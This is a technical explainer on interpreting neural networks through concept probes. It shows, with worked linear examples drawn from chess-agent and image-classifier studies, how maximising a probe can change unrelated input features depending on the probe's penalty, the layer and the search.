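# Visualising learned concepts by maximising a probe: dependence on the probe and changes to unrelated features

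## What it means to maximise a concept probe

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a chess position, into an output, such as a label or a move, through a long series of calculations whose intermediate numbers mean little to a person. Researchers train a small classifier, called a concept probe, on those numbers to test whether a human concept, such as "striped" or "the queen is under threat", can be read from them. Some researchers also use probes to make pictures, by altering an input little by little until the probe's output is high. They present the altered input as a view of what the network has learned about the concept.

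Pictures made by maximising a concept probe often contain changes with no obvious connection to the concept. For example, a search meant only to increase the threat to a queen may also remove a knight on the far side of the board. This change may reveal something about the network, or it may come from the probe or the search procedure, and the picture would look the same in each case.

### A threatened queen, from board to probe

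A network consists of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list of numbers called its activations. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, receives a position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids marking where each kind of piece stands. Each of its 20 main layers then produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, none of which is labelled.

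The label has to come from an external concept function. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as a function that assigns a number to each input. For the threatened queen, the function *f*(*s*) equals 1 if the player to move can capture the opponent's queen in position *s*, and 0 if not. A few lines of code can compute this from the rules of chess. The value depends on where the queen stands, which pieces attack it and what stands in the way. A pawn in a distant corner normally makes no difference, so losing it in the maximised input is an off-target change, meaning a change to something the concept function does not depend on.

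A linear probe connects the activations to the label. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no concept it then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained such a probe for the threatened queen on a small chess agent that plays on a 6 × 6 board. They used 250,000 positions in which the player to move could take the queen and 250,000 in which the player could not, and held back a fifth of the data for testing. For each position *s*ᵢ the training procedure reduces

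$$\|\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot L(s_i)+b)-f(s_i)\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|_1+\lambda|b|.$$

Here *L*(*s*ᵢ) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, **w** is the list of probe weights and *b* is the constant. The first term is the squared error between the probe's output and the true label. The rest is an L1 penalty, which adds λ for every unit of absolute weight (λ was 0.01 in the chess study). The penalty per unit stays the same however small a weight gets, so a weight ends up at exactly zero if it reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty. The probe therefore tends to use only a small share of the activations. The remaining weights define a direction in the layer's activation space, and researchers call a direction that represents a concept in this way a concept activation vector, or CAV.

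### What an accurate probe shows

High accuracy on positions held back from training shows that the concept is decodable from the layer, meaning that a weighted sum of activations is enough to tell threatened queens from safe ones. This is mainly evidence about how the layer represents the information, since the board already determines whether the queen can be taken. A layer cannot add information that its input lacks, but it can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

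AlphaZero gives good evidence of such rearrangement. McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy for queen captures rises over the early layers of the trained network. This fits the architecture, since each convolution covers only a 3 × 3 patch of the board, and information needs several layers to travel along a bishop's diagonal. The journal version of the study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), compares its probes with three baselines: probes on the raw input, probes on a network with random weights, and probes trained on random labels. The baselines matter because a probe can detect some concepts before the network has learned to play. Hammersborg and Strümke could detect material advantage and the availability of checkmate in the 6 × 6 agent at the start of training. They attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which carry the input forward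 past the layers.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can fail on information that a non-linear one recovers. McGrath and colleagues describe a failure closer to the queen example. Suppose a layer marks a capturable queen with a positive activation on the queen's square. A strongly penalised probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and miss capturable queens elsewhere, although the network represents them all equally well.

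None of this shows that the network uses the concept when it picks a move. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this possibility by training language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and 50% for guessing. Much of the accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. In a companion experiment, replacing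 those vectors with random ones cut the accuracy for that design from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Ravichander's group showed that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations even when the model cannot use it. More recent work tests use directly by editing the activations and observing the output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with its value for someone born in another decade. If the model's predicted decade shifts to match, the direction is intervention-faithful, meaning that changing the activations along it changes the output as changing the concept would. The probe with no penalty on its weights had the lowest decoding error (0.067, against 0.25 for a penalised one), but swapping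 along its direction left the squared error between the predicted and intended decades at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced that error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved with a direction fitted to the outcome of the edits themselves. The queen probe also has a penalty, though of a different kind, so it may not fail in the same way, but its decoding accuracy would not show whether it did.

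Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whose direction earlier work had tied to behaviour. They split the activations into thousands of separate features and ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The top of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A large change in the probe's reading can therefore accompany a small change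 in behaviour, which is a problem for any method that aims only to change the probe's reading.

### From single units to probes

The technique of maximising something inside a network is older than concept probes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what a single unit deep in an image network responds to. They looked for the input of a fixed overall size that activates the unit most:

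$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho}h_{ij}(\theta,x),$$

where *h*ᵢⱼ is the activation of unit *i* in layer *j*, θ the network's weights and ρ the permitted size. The search began with random pixels. At each step it computed how the unit's activation would respond to a small change in every pixel, moved all the pixels in the direction that raised the activation, and rescaled the image to the average size in the dataset. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same idea as an update rule, *x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*, with step size η and the network's weights frozen. Erhan's group tried nine random starts per unit and, to their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern. That is reassuring evidence, for small networks trained on digits and image patches, that the picture belonged to the unit and not to the starting noise.

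Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the procedure to directions that people choose. They trained a linear classifier to separate images of a concept from random images and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the CAV. Then, starting from random noise, they optimised an image to activate the CAV as strongly as possible. They did this for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and took the images' resemblance to these concepts as confirmation that the CAVs reflect them.

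A unit is part of the network, whereas a CAV also depends on the example images and the procedure used to train the classifier. A corgi image made by maximising a CAV is therefore evidence about the network and the CAV's training combined. Kim and colleagues used the image to check the CAV, which is more cautious than using it to draw conclusions about the network, but viewers who already know the word "corgi" are likely to judge the resemblance generously.

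The AlphaZero study then applied probing to chess, where code can label hundreds of thousands of positions. McGrath's group trained probes for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish and for 116 of its own, at every layer and at many points during training. The group didn't generate positions that maximise a probe, but it discussed what intervening on a concept would involve and found that chess concepts can rarely be changed independently. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes later work on the same system, in which researchers moved from human concepts to vectors found inside the network, and taught some of these to four grandmasters. Hammersborg and Strümke kept the human concept and its probe, and used the probe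 to find board positions that maximise its output.

### Concept backpropagation

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, start from a particular input and look for a small change to it that brings a trained probe to a chosen output. The search minimises

$$\lambda_1\,|P(L(s\odot s^*))-o|+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{dist}(s,s^*).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is the starting input, for instance a chess position in which the queen is safe.
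- *s*\* is the change that the search adjusts. In other work an asterisk often marks the finished result, but here it marks only the change.
- ⊙ is whatever operation applies the change to the input. For a table of numbers it is addition. For chess it removes and adds pieces.
- *L* is the network up to the chosen layer, and *P* is the trained probe on that layer.
- *o* is the probe output that the researcher wants, such as 1 for "threatened".
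- dist is the distance penalty, a measure of how far the altered input *s* ⊙ *s*\* lies from *s*.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the search cares about the probe's output and about staying close. They are separate from the λ in the probe's training.

"Maximise" is slightly imprecise, since the objective is to bring the probe's output as close as possible to a target *o*. For a yes-or-no concept with a target of 1, this is the same as maximising the output, because the sigmoid always stays below 1. For a concept measured on an open scale, raising the output past *o* doesn't improve the objective.

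A toy example with two numerical inputs shows one step. The input *x*₁ measures how directly a rook attacks the queen, and *x*₂ describes some pawns on the far wing that don't affect the threat. The layer has two activations, 2*x*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₂. The probe gives them weights 1 and 0.5 and adds the constant −1.5. The starting input is (0, 1), the target is 1, and both λ₁ and the step size are 1.

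Running the network forward gives activations of 0 and 1. The probe's weighted sum is 0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the sigmoid converts this to an output of 0.27, which is 0.73 below the target. The search then works backwards from the output. The sigmoid's slope is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20, so the output rises by roughly 0.20 for each unit added to the weighted sum. A unit increase in *x*₁ acts through both activations and adds 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 to the sum, while a unit increase in *x*₂ adds 0.5. Multiplying each increase by the slope gives a gradient of 0.49 for *x*₁ and 0.10 for *x*₂, and the update moves the input to (0.49, 1.10). The probe's output is 0.57 on the next forward pass.

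The distance penalty has no effect on that first step because the input has not yet moved. After that, it pulls the input back towards its starting point. If dist is the straight-line distance, as in Hammersborg and Strümke's table example, the pull has constant strength λ₂ however far the input has moved, and the search settles where the pull balances the push from the probe. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed throughout.

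Concept backpropagation starts from a given input, and the finding is the difference between that input and the result. Without the original input, no one could point to a particular pawn and call its disappearance off-target. With an image grown from noise, there is no original for comparison, so every visible feature needs explaining. Methods that start from noise usually add an image prior, a rule or second network that keeps the result looking natural. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, warns that a feature in the picture may come from the prior, the network or both.

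### What the altered input is evidence of

Hammersborg and Strümke present the result as showing both the information a trained probe uses and how the network itself represents the concept. The objective directly supports the first claim, because the search follows the probe's gradient and so finds changes that this probe, on this layer, responds to. The second claim needs further argument, because a different probe on the same layer might be just as accurate and produce a different picture. The paper uses one probe for each concept and compares no alternatives.

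The general objective does not include the network's output. For the chess agent, deleting every layer above *L* would not change the altered position that the search returns. Like probing itself, the method can therefore pick out a concept that is decodable from layer *L* but that the network does not use. A maximised position cannot show on its own that the agent uses information about the threat to the queen when it chooses a move.

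The problem is most acute for off-target changes, because they have three possible sources. In the toy example, all three contributed to the change in *x*₂, which was unrelated to the threat.

The probe is one cause of the change in the pawns. It put weight on the mixed activation *x*₁ + *x*₂, although the other activation, 2*x*₁, would have identified the threat on its own. Maximising a probe with weight 1 on 2*x*₁ and 0 on the mixed activation would not have changed the pawns. Real probes can easily have the same problem, because anything that tends to accompany the concept in the training examples can receive a weight. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), a later paper from Strümke's group, uses the term concept alignment for the degree to which a direction captures the intended concept, and concludes that a probe's accuracy is an unreliable measure of it.

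Off-target changes can also come from the network. In the example, a single activation in the network's layer combined the threat and the pawns. A real network may mix features so much that no accurate linear probe can avoid the mixing. We would then learn something from an off-target change about how the network stores the concept, and this interpretation makes the method attractive.

The result also depends on the search method. Here the search penalised the total distance moved, so a small change in *x*₂ added very little to the penalty. With the same network and probe, but a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change in each input separately, *x*₂ would not have changed at all, because changing it can never raise the probe's output by more than 0.125 per unit. Starting points, step sizes, image priors and the rules for adding and removing chess pieces are also search choices that can affect the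 result.

Hammersborg and Strümke found off-target changes in several experiments and did not explain them all in the same way. Their search for a higher ratio of bedrooms to occupants in tabular housing data also raised the total number of rooms, which they attributed to entangled features in the network. Their chess search altered pieces with no apparent bearing on the queen. They allowed that the network's representation might be responsible, but strongly suspected the discreteness of chess, which is a property of the space being searched. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments used only one probe for each concept, so they cannot rule out that the probe produced the extra changes in either case.

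## How a probe's weights become changes in the input

In the earlier example with the rook and the pawns, the pawns changed because the probe put weight on an activation that depended on both the pawns and the threat. In many layers, even the most accurate probe has to put weight on activations that carry no information about the concept. The effect of those weights on the finished picture depends on whether the search changes the input or the activations.

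### Reading a concept and writing it

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with classifiers that read mental states from brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Channel 2 carries none of the signal, yet its weight is as large as channel 1's, so the size of a weight doesn't show how strongly a channel carries the signal.

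A classifier can even give the empty channel the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in channel 1. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04, yet the optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The classifier's output then has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. This works because the noise in the two channels is correlated, so channel 2 can be used to estimate the noise in channel 1. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses the term suppressor variable for a feature like this, which contains no information about the target by itself but makes other features more useful.

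Haufe and colleagues therefore keep two directions apart. The filter direction is the set of weights that best reads the concept out of the activations. The pattern direction is the direction in which the activations move, on average, when the concept changes. For a single concept, one multiplication converts the filter **w** into the pattern **a**:

$$\mathbf{a}\propto\Sigma\,\mathbf{w},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much each pair of them varies together. If the probe comes from ordinary least squares, the result is proportional to the covariance of each activation with the concept label. For a yes-or-no label this is just the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend that difference as a CAV in place of the classifier's weights. Doumanoglou,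 Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use plainer names for the same pair: a decoding direction for reading a concept and an encoding direction for writing it.

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applies the distinction to neural networks with a two-dimensional example. The signal lies along (1, 0), a distractor lies along (1, 1), and the weights that extract the signal are (1, −1). If the distractor rotates, the weights must rotate too to stay perpendicular to it. If the signal rotates instead, only the sign and length of the weights change, so the distractor almost entirely determines their direction. Anything in a layer that varies for reasons other than the concept counts as a distractor, including other concepts. A filter for the threatened queen may therefore depend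 as much on how the layer stores pawn structure as on how it stores the threat.

The size of the gap between filter and pattern depends on the data. The two coincide if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues simulated a harder case, a 64-channel recording that was 10% signal, 60% structured distractor and 30% noise. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty on the absolute weights raised this to 0.65 and a penalty on the squared weights to 0.76, but all three classifiers still put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained no signal. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix raised the correlation to at least 0.96 for all three. Kindermans and colleagues found a similar gap in real image networks, as did Pahde and colleagues.

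### A two-feature example

A small derivation shows what the gap does to a maximised input. Let the input consist of two numbers, the concept *c* and an unrelated feature *n*. They are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The layer has two activations,

$$z_1=c+n,\qquad z_2=n.$$

This is the heartbeat example with the network in place of the recording equipment. Raising *c* by one unit moves the activations by (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the pattern direction. Raising *n* by one unit moves them by (1, 1), the distractor's direction.

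The probe is a ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty *l* on the squared weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}-c)^2\big]+l\,\|\mathbf{w}\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2+l&1\\1&1+l\end{pmatrix}\mathbf{w}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mathbf{w}\propto(1+l,\,-1).$$

The matrix is the covariance matrix of the activations with *l* added along its diagonal, and the vector on the right contains the covariance of each activation with *c*. Without a penalty, the weights are (1, −1) and the probe's output *z*₁ − *z*₂ equals *c*. As the penalty grows, the weight on *z*₂ shrinks relative to the weight on *z*₁, and the direction approaches the pattern (1, 0).

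This drift from filter to pattern also occurs outside the example. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) shows that, for two classes, ridge estimates trace a path between the best discriminating direction and the difference of means. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain that the filter maximises the squared correlation with the concept, while the difference of means maximises that squared correlation multiplied by the variance of the activations along the direction. In the example, activations along the filter predict the concept perfectly, with a squared correlation of 1, but their variance is only ½. Along the pattern, the squared correlation is ½ and the variance is 2.

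Now suppose that a search changes the input to raise the probe's output. Written in terms of the input, the output is proportional to

$$(1+l)(c+n)-n=(1+l)\,c+l\,n.$$

The gradient is therefore (1 + *l*, *l*), and *n* changes by *l*/(1 + *l*) for every unit of change in *c*.

Suppose instead that a researcher takes a step along the weights in activation space, adding (1 + *l*, −1) to the activations. The step lowers *n* by 1, because *z*₂ is *n*, and raises *c* by 2 + *l*, because *c* is *z*₁ − *z*₂. So *n* changes by −1/(2 + *l*) for every unit of change in *c*.

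| Penalty *l* | Direction of the weights | Change in *n* per unit of *c*, searching in the input | Change in *n* per unit of *c*, stepping along the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| Towards infinity | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Maximising the unpenalised probe changes no unrelated features in the input, even though its step in activation space changes them the most. Penalising the probe heavily keeps unrelated features out of the activation step but introduces changes to them in the input.

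The same calculation works for the queen probe's penalty, which is on absolute weights. Replacing the ridge term with λ times the absolute weights gives the solution (1 − λ, −(1 − 1.5λ)) until λ reaches 2/3, when the weight on *z*₂ becomes zero. At or above that value, an input search changes *n* as much as *c*. With the chess study's λ of 0.01, *n* would change by only about half a per cent as much as *c* in this example. We can't infer much about the chess network from this, because a penalty's effect depends on the size of the activations. If both activations were a hundred times smaller, the weights would have to be a hundred times larger to produce the same output, and a λ of 0.01 would be enough to remove *z*₂ from the probe.

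### Why the two kinds of step disagree

The chain rule accounts for the reversal. The Jacobian *J* is the table of how strongly each activation responds to each input:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the Jacobian *J* are the pattern (1, 0) for *c* and the distractor direction (1, 1) for *n*. A gradient search in the input changes *c* and *n* in proportion to *J*ᵀ**w**, where **w** is the vector of probe weights. Each entry is the dot product of **w** with one column of *J*. For the weights (1, −1), the gradient for *n* is **w** · (1, 1) = 0, because changing *n* moves both activations equally and their contributions to the output cancel.

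A step along the weights skips this calculation. The change in the input that would produce the step is *J*⁻¹**w**, which uses the inverse of the Jacobian instead of the transpose. To lower *z*₂ by 1, *n* has to fall by 1, because nothing else feeds into *z*₂. The negative weight that removes *n* from the readout therefore makes the edit change *n*. The transpose and the inverse of a matrix are proportional only if the matrix rotates or mirrors its inputs and stretches them all equally. A layer that adds *n* to *c* does not do this, so the two input changes differ.

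An input search also changes the activations. If the input moves by *J*ᵀ**w**, the activations move by *JJ*ᵀ**w**. In this example, *c* and *n* are independent with variance 1, so *JJ*ᵀ is the covariance matrix Σ and the activations move along Σ**w**. This is Haufe and colleagues' formula for turning a filter into a pattern, so sending the gradient back through the layer performs the same conversion.

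Using a pattern instead of a filter as the CAV changes unrelated features less when taking a step in activation space, but more when the CAV is the readout in an input search. Maximising a probe with weights (1, 0) raises *c* and *n* by equal amounts. Pahde and colleagues recommend patterns for testing how sensitive a network's prediction is to a concept and for removing a concept that the network relies on by mistake. Both uses work on activations, so the example supports their advice there, but it doesn't support extending the advice to maximised inputs.

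Another weakness of a step in activation space is that it depends on units. Suppose the layer stores *k* times *n* in *z*₂, so that *z*₂ = *kn*. The perfect weights become (1, −1/*k*), and an input search still leaves *n* unchanged. But a step along the weights changes *n* by −1/(*k*² + 1) for each unit of *c*, which is about −0.01 for *k* = 10 and about −0.99 for *k* = 0.1. The rescaling changes neither the information in the layer nor the probe's accuracy. Pahde and colleagues illustrate the same sensitivity by multiplying the concept's axis by 1,000. The classifier's weights then no longer align with the concept's direction, while the pattern still does.

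### Which calculation a published method performs

Concept backpropagation can use either calculation, depending on the kind of data. For the housing table, Hammersborg and Strümke search over the raw input features, so the gradient passes through the network and the transposed Jacobian applies. For images, they found it unhelpful to search directly over pixels, because large amounts of faint noise could raise the probe's output. They therefore search in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it.

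In their experiment with handwritten digits, the concept is "loopiness", or whether the standard way of drawing the digit includes a closed loop. The probe reads the same code that the search changes, so the Jacobian of the probe's input with respect to the code is the identity matrix. Apart from the pull of the distance penalty, the search moves straight along the probe's weights, and the decoder then turns the resulting code into an image. The last column of the table shows this case, where an accurate, unpenalised probe gives the largest off-target change.

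In their clothing experiment, the search again changes an autoencoder's code, but the probe reads a layer in a separate classifier. The gradient has to pass back through the classifier and the decoder, so the probe's weights are again multiplied by a transposed Jacobian, this time taken with respect to the code. Two pictures from the same paper, both made by searching a latent space, can therefore change in opposite ways under a stronger ridge penalty on the probe. The sigmoid on the probe's output doesn't affect this, because it scales the gradient without changing its direction.

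Stepping along a probe's weights is also common outside visualisation. *RAPTOR* (2026) steers a model's output by fitting a ridge-penalised logistic probe and adding its direction, times a chosen strength, to the model's activations. The method tunes the penalty on validation data for stability. In the two-feature example, a larger penalty would also make the step cleaner. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which steers chemical properties in a latent space, treats ridge regression as a tool for prediction and ordinary regression as the cleaner choice for steering, although ordinary regression is the worst case in the example. The choice may matter little there, because training a variational autoencoder pushes the latent coordinates towards being uncorrelated with equal variance, which makes the filter and pattern nearly the same. The example agrees with the birth-year experiment by Emneby,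 Yocum and Allen, in which edits along a penalised probe's direction worked better than edits along the more accurate unpenalised one. Their networks are far more complicated than the example, so the agreement could have another cause.

Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's decision, raise the same issue. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses this for an optimal linear classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. The nearest point on the decision boundary lies along the weight vector from the input, so the explanation changes the suppressor whenever the two features are correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that a counterfactual can recommend changing something that has no effect on the real target. In such cases the classifier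 reads the input features directly, so no intermediate layer can turn the filter back into a pattern.

### A perfect probe hides the layer

The clean result at *l* = 0 looks like good news for searches in the input. Unfortunately, it comes at the cost of what the picture was supposed to show. Suppose a probe is perfect in the strict sense that its output equals the concept function for every possible input:

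$$P(L(x))=f(x).$$

The gradient of the probe's output is then the gradient of *f*, which does not depend on the layer *L*. Given the same starting point, search and distance penalty, the maximised input would be the same for any layer from which the probe can compute the concept perfectly. Maximising the concept function directly, without the network, would also produce the same input.

In a variant of the example, *z*₁ = *c* + *kn* and *z*₂ = *n*, where *k* measures how heavily the layer mixes the unrelated feature into the activation that carries the concept. The perfect weights are (1, −*k*), and the probe's output is then *c* for every value of *k*. Maximising the probe therefore gives the same picture whether the layer stores the concept by itself (*k* = 0) or adds five times *n* to it (*k* = 5).

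An imperfect probe does let the layer show through. With a ridge penalty the weights are proportional to (1 + *l*, −*k*), and an input search changes *n* by

$$\frac{k\,l}{1+l}$$

for every unit of *c*. More mixing in the layer gives a larger off-target change, as one would hope. But so does a larger penalty. A layer with *k* = 2 and a penalty of 1 gives a change of exactly 1, and so does a layer with *k* = 5 and a penalty of ¼. Someone who knew this formula and the penalty could solve for *k*. No such formula exists for a real layer, and the nearest substitute is to fit several probes with different penalties and compare the pictures.

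Hammersborg and Strümke consider detecting entanglement, as with the extra rooms in the housing data, a main benefit of their method over ordinary probing. In the two-feature example, however, the method reveals entanglement only to the extent that the probe fails to cancel the entangled feature. A picture with no off-target changes is therefore not evidence that the layer stores the concept separately, and the size of an off-target change depends on both the layer's entanglement and the probe's failure to cancel it.

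A probe can have perfect accuracy without meeting the strict definition of perfection. Suppose *c* is always 1 or −1 and *n* is always ½ or −½. The sign of *z*₁ = *c* + *n* then always matches the sign of *c*, so a probe that reads *z*₁ alone classifies every example correctly. Maximising it still changes *n* as much as *c*. Yes-or-no labels determine only which side of the boundary each example should fall on, and many directions may put every example on the correct side. This is common in practice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that an unpenalised logistic regression could perfectly separate the training examples for all 148 concepts they tested, because the layers had far more activations than there were examples. The dilemma therefore does not apply to real probes in its pure form, but only because their labels leave the gradient partly undetermined, and the fitting procedure determines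 the rest.

### An accurate probe for a different feature

So far the layer has contained the concept. Now suppose it contains only *n*, so its single activation is *z* = *n*, and that *n* and *c* are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. In the chess setting, *n* might be a feature of the position that usually accompanies a threat to the queen. The probe must classify *c* as above or below zero, and the most accurate way to do this is to use the sign of *n*.

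It will usually be right. To see how often, write *n* = 0.9*c* + 0.436*e*, where *e* is independent noise with variance 1 and 0.436 is the square root of 1 − 0.9². The pairs (*c*, *e*) spread evenly in all directions around the origin. The signs of *c* and *n* disagree only inside two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(0.9), or about 26 degrees. These take up 52 of the 360 degrees, so the signs disagree about 14% of the time. The accuracy is

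$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(0.9)}{\pi}\approx 0.86.$$

The Jacobian is zero for *c*, since changing *c* while holding *n* fixed does not change the activation, even though many researchers would take 86% as fair evidence that the layer represents the concept. The search therefore changes only *n*, so every change it makes is off-target. If the starting input has *c* = −1, the maximised input also has *c* = −1, however high the probe's output climbs. Once *n* reaches 2, this input is also very unusual. Inputs with *n* = 2 have an average *c* of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.436, so *c* = −1 is more than six standard deviations below the average.

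A probe's accuracy does not show how much maximising the probe will change *c*. If *c* and *n* are also Gaussian in the earlier two-activation example, the output of the ridge probe with *l* = 1 has a correlation of 0.894 with *c*, and the same formula gives an accuracy of 85%. Maximising that probe changes *c* twice as much as *n*, whereas maximising the probe in the present case, which is slightly more accurate, does not change *c*.

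Converting the filter into a pattern doesn't help either, because a layer with one activation has only one direction. Haufe and colleagues accept that if two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one will also highlight channels that belong to the other, and that the data alone cannot show whether the correlation is natural or comes from the design of the experiment. Fel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the unwanted concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to estimate its direction.

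In this second case the off-target change does come from the network. The layer has discarded *c*, so a picture in which only *n* changes reflects the layer correctly. But the same picture would appear if the layer contained both features and the probe read only *n*. To tell these two possibilities apart, a researcher could test whether any other probe on the layer can detect *c* in examples where *n* is held constant.

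### Where the linear examples stop

The Jacobian in these examples is the same for every input, but in a real network it depends on the input. The search direction therefore changes at each step, and a search may start by changing the concept and end by changing something else. A probe can also match the concept function on every ordinary input but differ from it on the unusual inputs that the search reaches. The perfect-probe argument applies only if the probe matches the concept function along the whole search path.

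The layer in the main example also has as many activations as inputs, so *J* has an inverse and every step in activation space corresponds to some input. Layers often have many more activations than the input has independent features. Most steps along a probe's weights then lead to activations that no input produces, so the changes in *c* and *n* are undefined. A decoder can still produce an image from the edited activations, but the image will depend partly on the decoder.

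In this example, *c* and *n* are separate inputs with natural units. In a photograph, no single pixel represents the stripes. Even when inputs are separate, a one-unit change in the number of rooms is not obviously comparable with a one-unit change in income. An input search depends on these units whenever the gradient for *n* is not exactly zero. Measuring *n* in units half as large doubles its numerical value and halves its gradient, so the same update rule changes *n* by only a quarter as much in the original units. A distance penalty that weights inputs differently has a similar effect. The value at *l* = 0 is zero in any units, but the intermediate values in the table are specific to this example and should not be read as estimates for a real network.

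## Correlated features in the examples used to train the probe

The last example showed that a probe can be 86% accurate on a layer that contains only a feature correlated with the concept. Such correlations are common in photographs, such as cars with roads, boats with water and horses with grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies on these correlated features, and made pictures from the probes to see what they respond to.

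### A car probe trained without cars

The experiments use ResNet50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and read activations from a block near its output. The concepts come from Broden, a collection of images with outlines marking where each object is. The group kept every object that appears in at least 150 images and fills at least 1% of the image area, which left 148 concepts. Each probe is a logistic regression without a penalty, trained on 50 images that contain the object and 50 that don't. For the concept "car", the main experiment runs as follows:

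1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with cars and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without cars, and collect the ones it wrongly classifies as containing a car until there are 50.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives, now labelled "car", from images without cars.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain cars.

The second probe's training set contains no cars. Averaged over the 148 concepts, false-positive probes like this one still classified 74% of the test images correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. This may be because the false positives contain features that often occur with the concept. Those for "car" show roads and buildings, and the sky seems to matter for "building".

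The group also found a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 between the directions of the two probes, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Probes for the related concepts sink and toilet had a similarity of only 0.44, although countertop and toilet reached 0.535. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spuriously correlated features, which predict the concept but are not causally necessary for it.

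The 74% is good evidence that a probe can score well without examples of its concept. The 0.62 is harder to interpret, because part of the similarity may be built into the procedure. The published algorithm gives both probes the same 50 negative images. Suppose the activations were pure noise and each direction was simply a difference of means. Call the mean activations **p** for the positives, **q** for the false positives and **m** for the shared negatives. In a space with very many dimensions, three independent noise vectors like these are nearly perpendicular and have about the same length *r*, so

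$$\frac{(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{m})\cdot(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{m})}{\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{m}\|\,\|\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{m}\|}\approx\frac{r^2}{\sqrt2\,r\cdot\sqrt2\,r}=\frac12.$$

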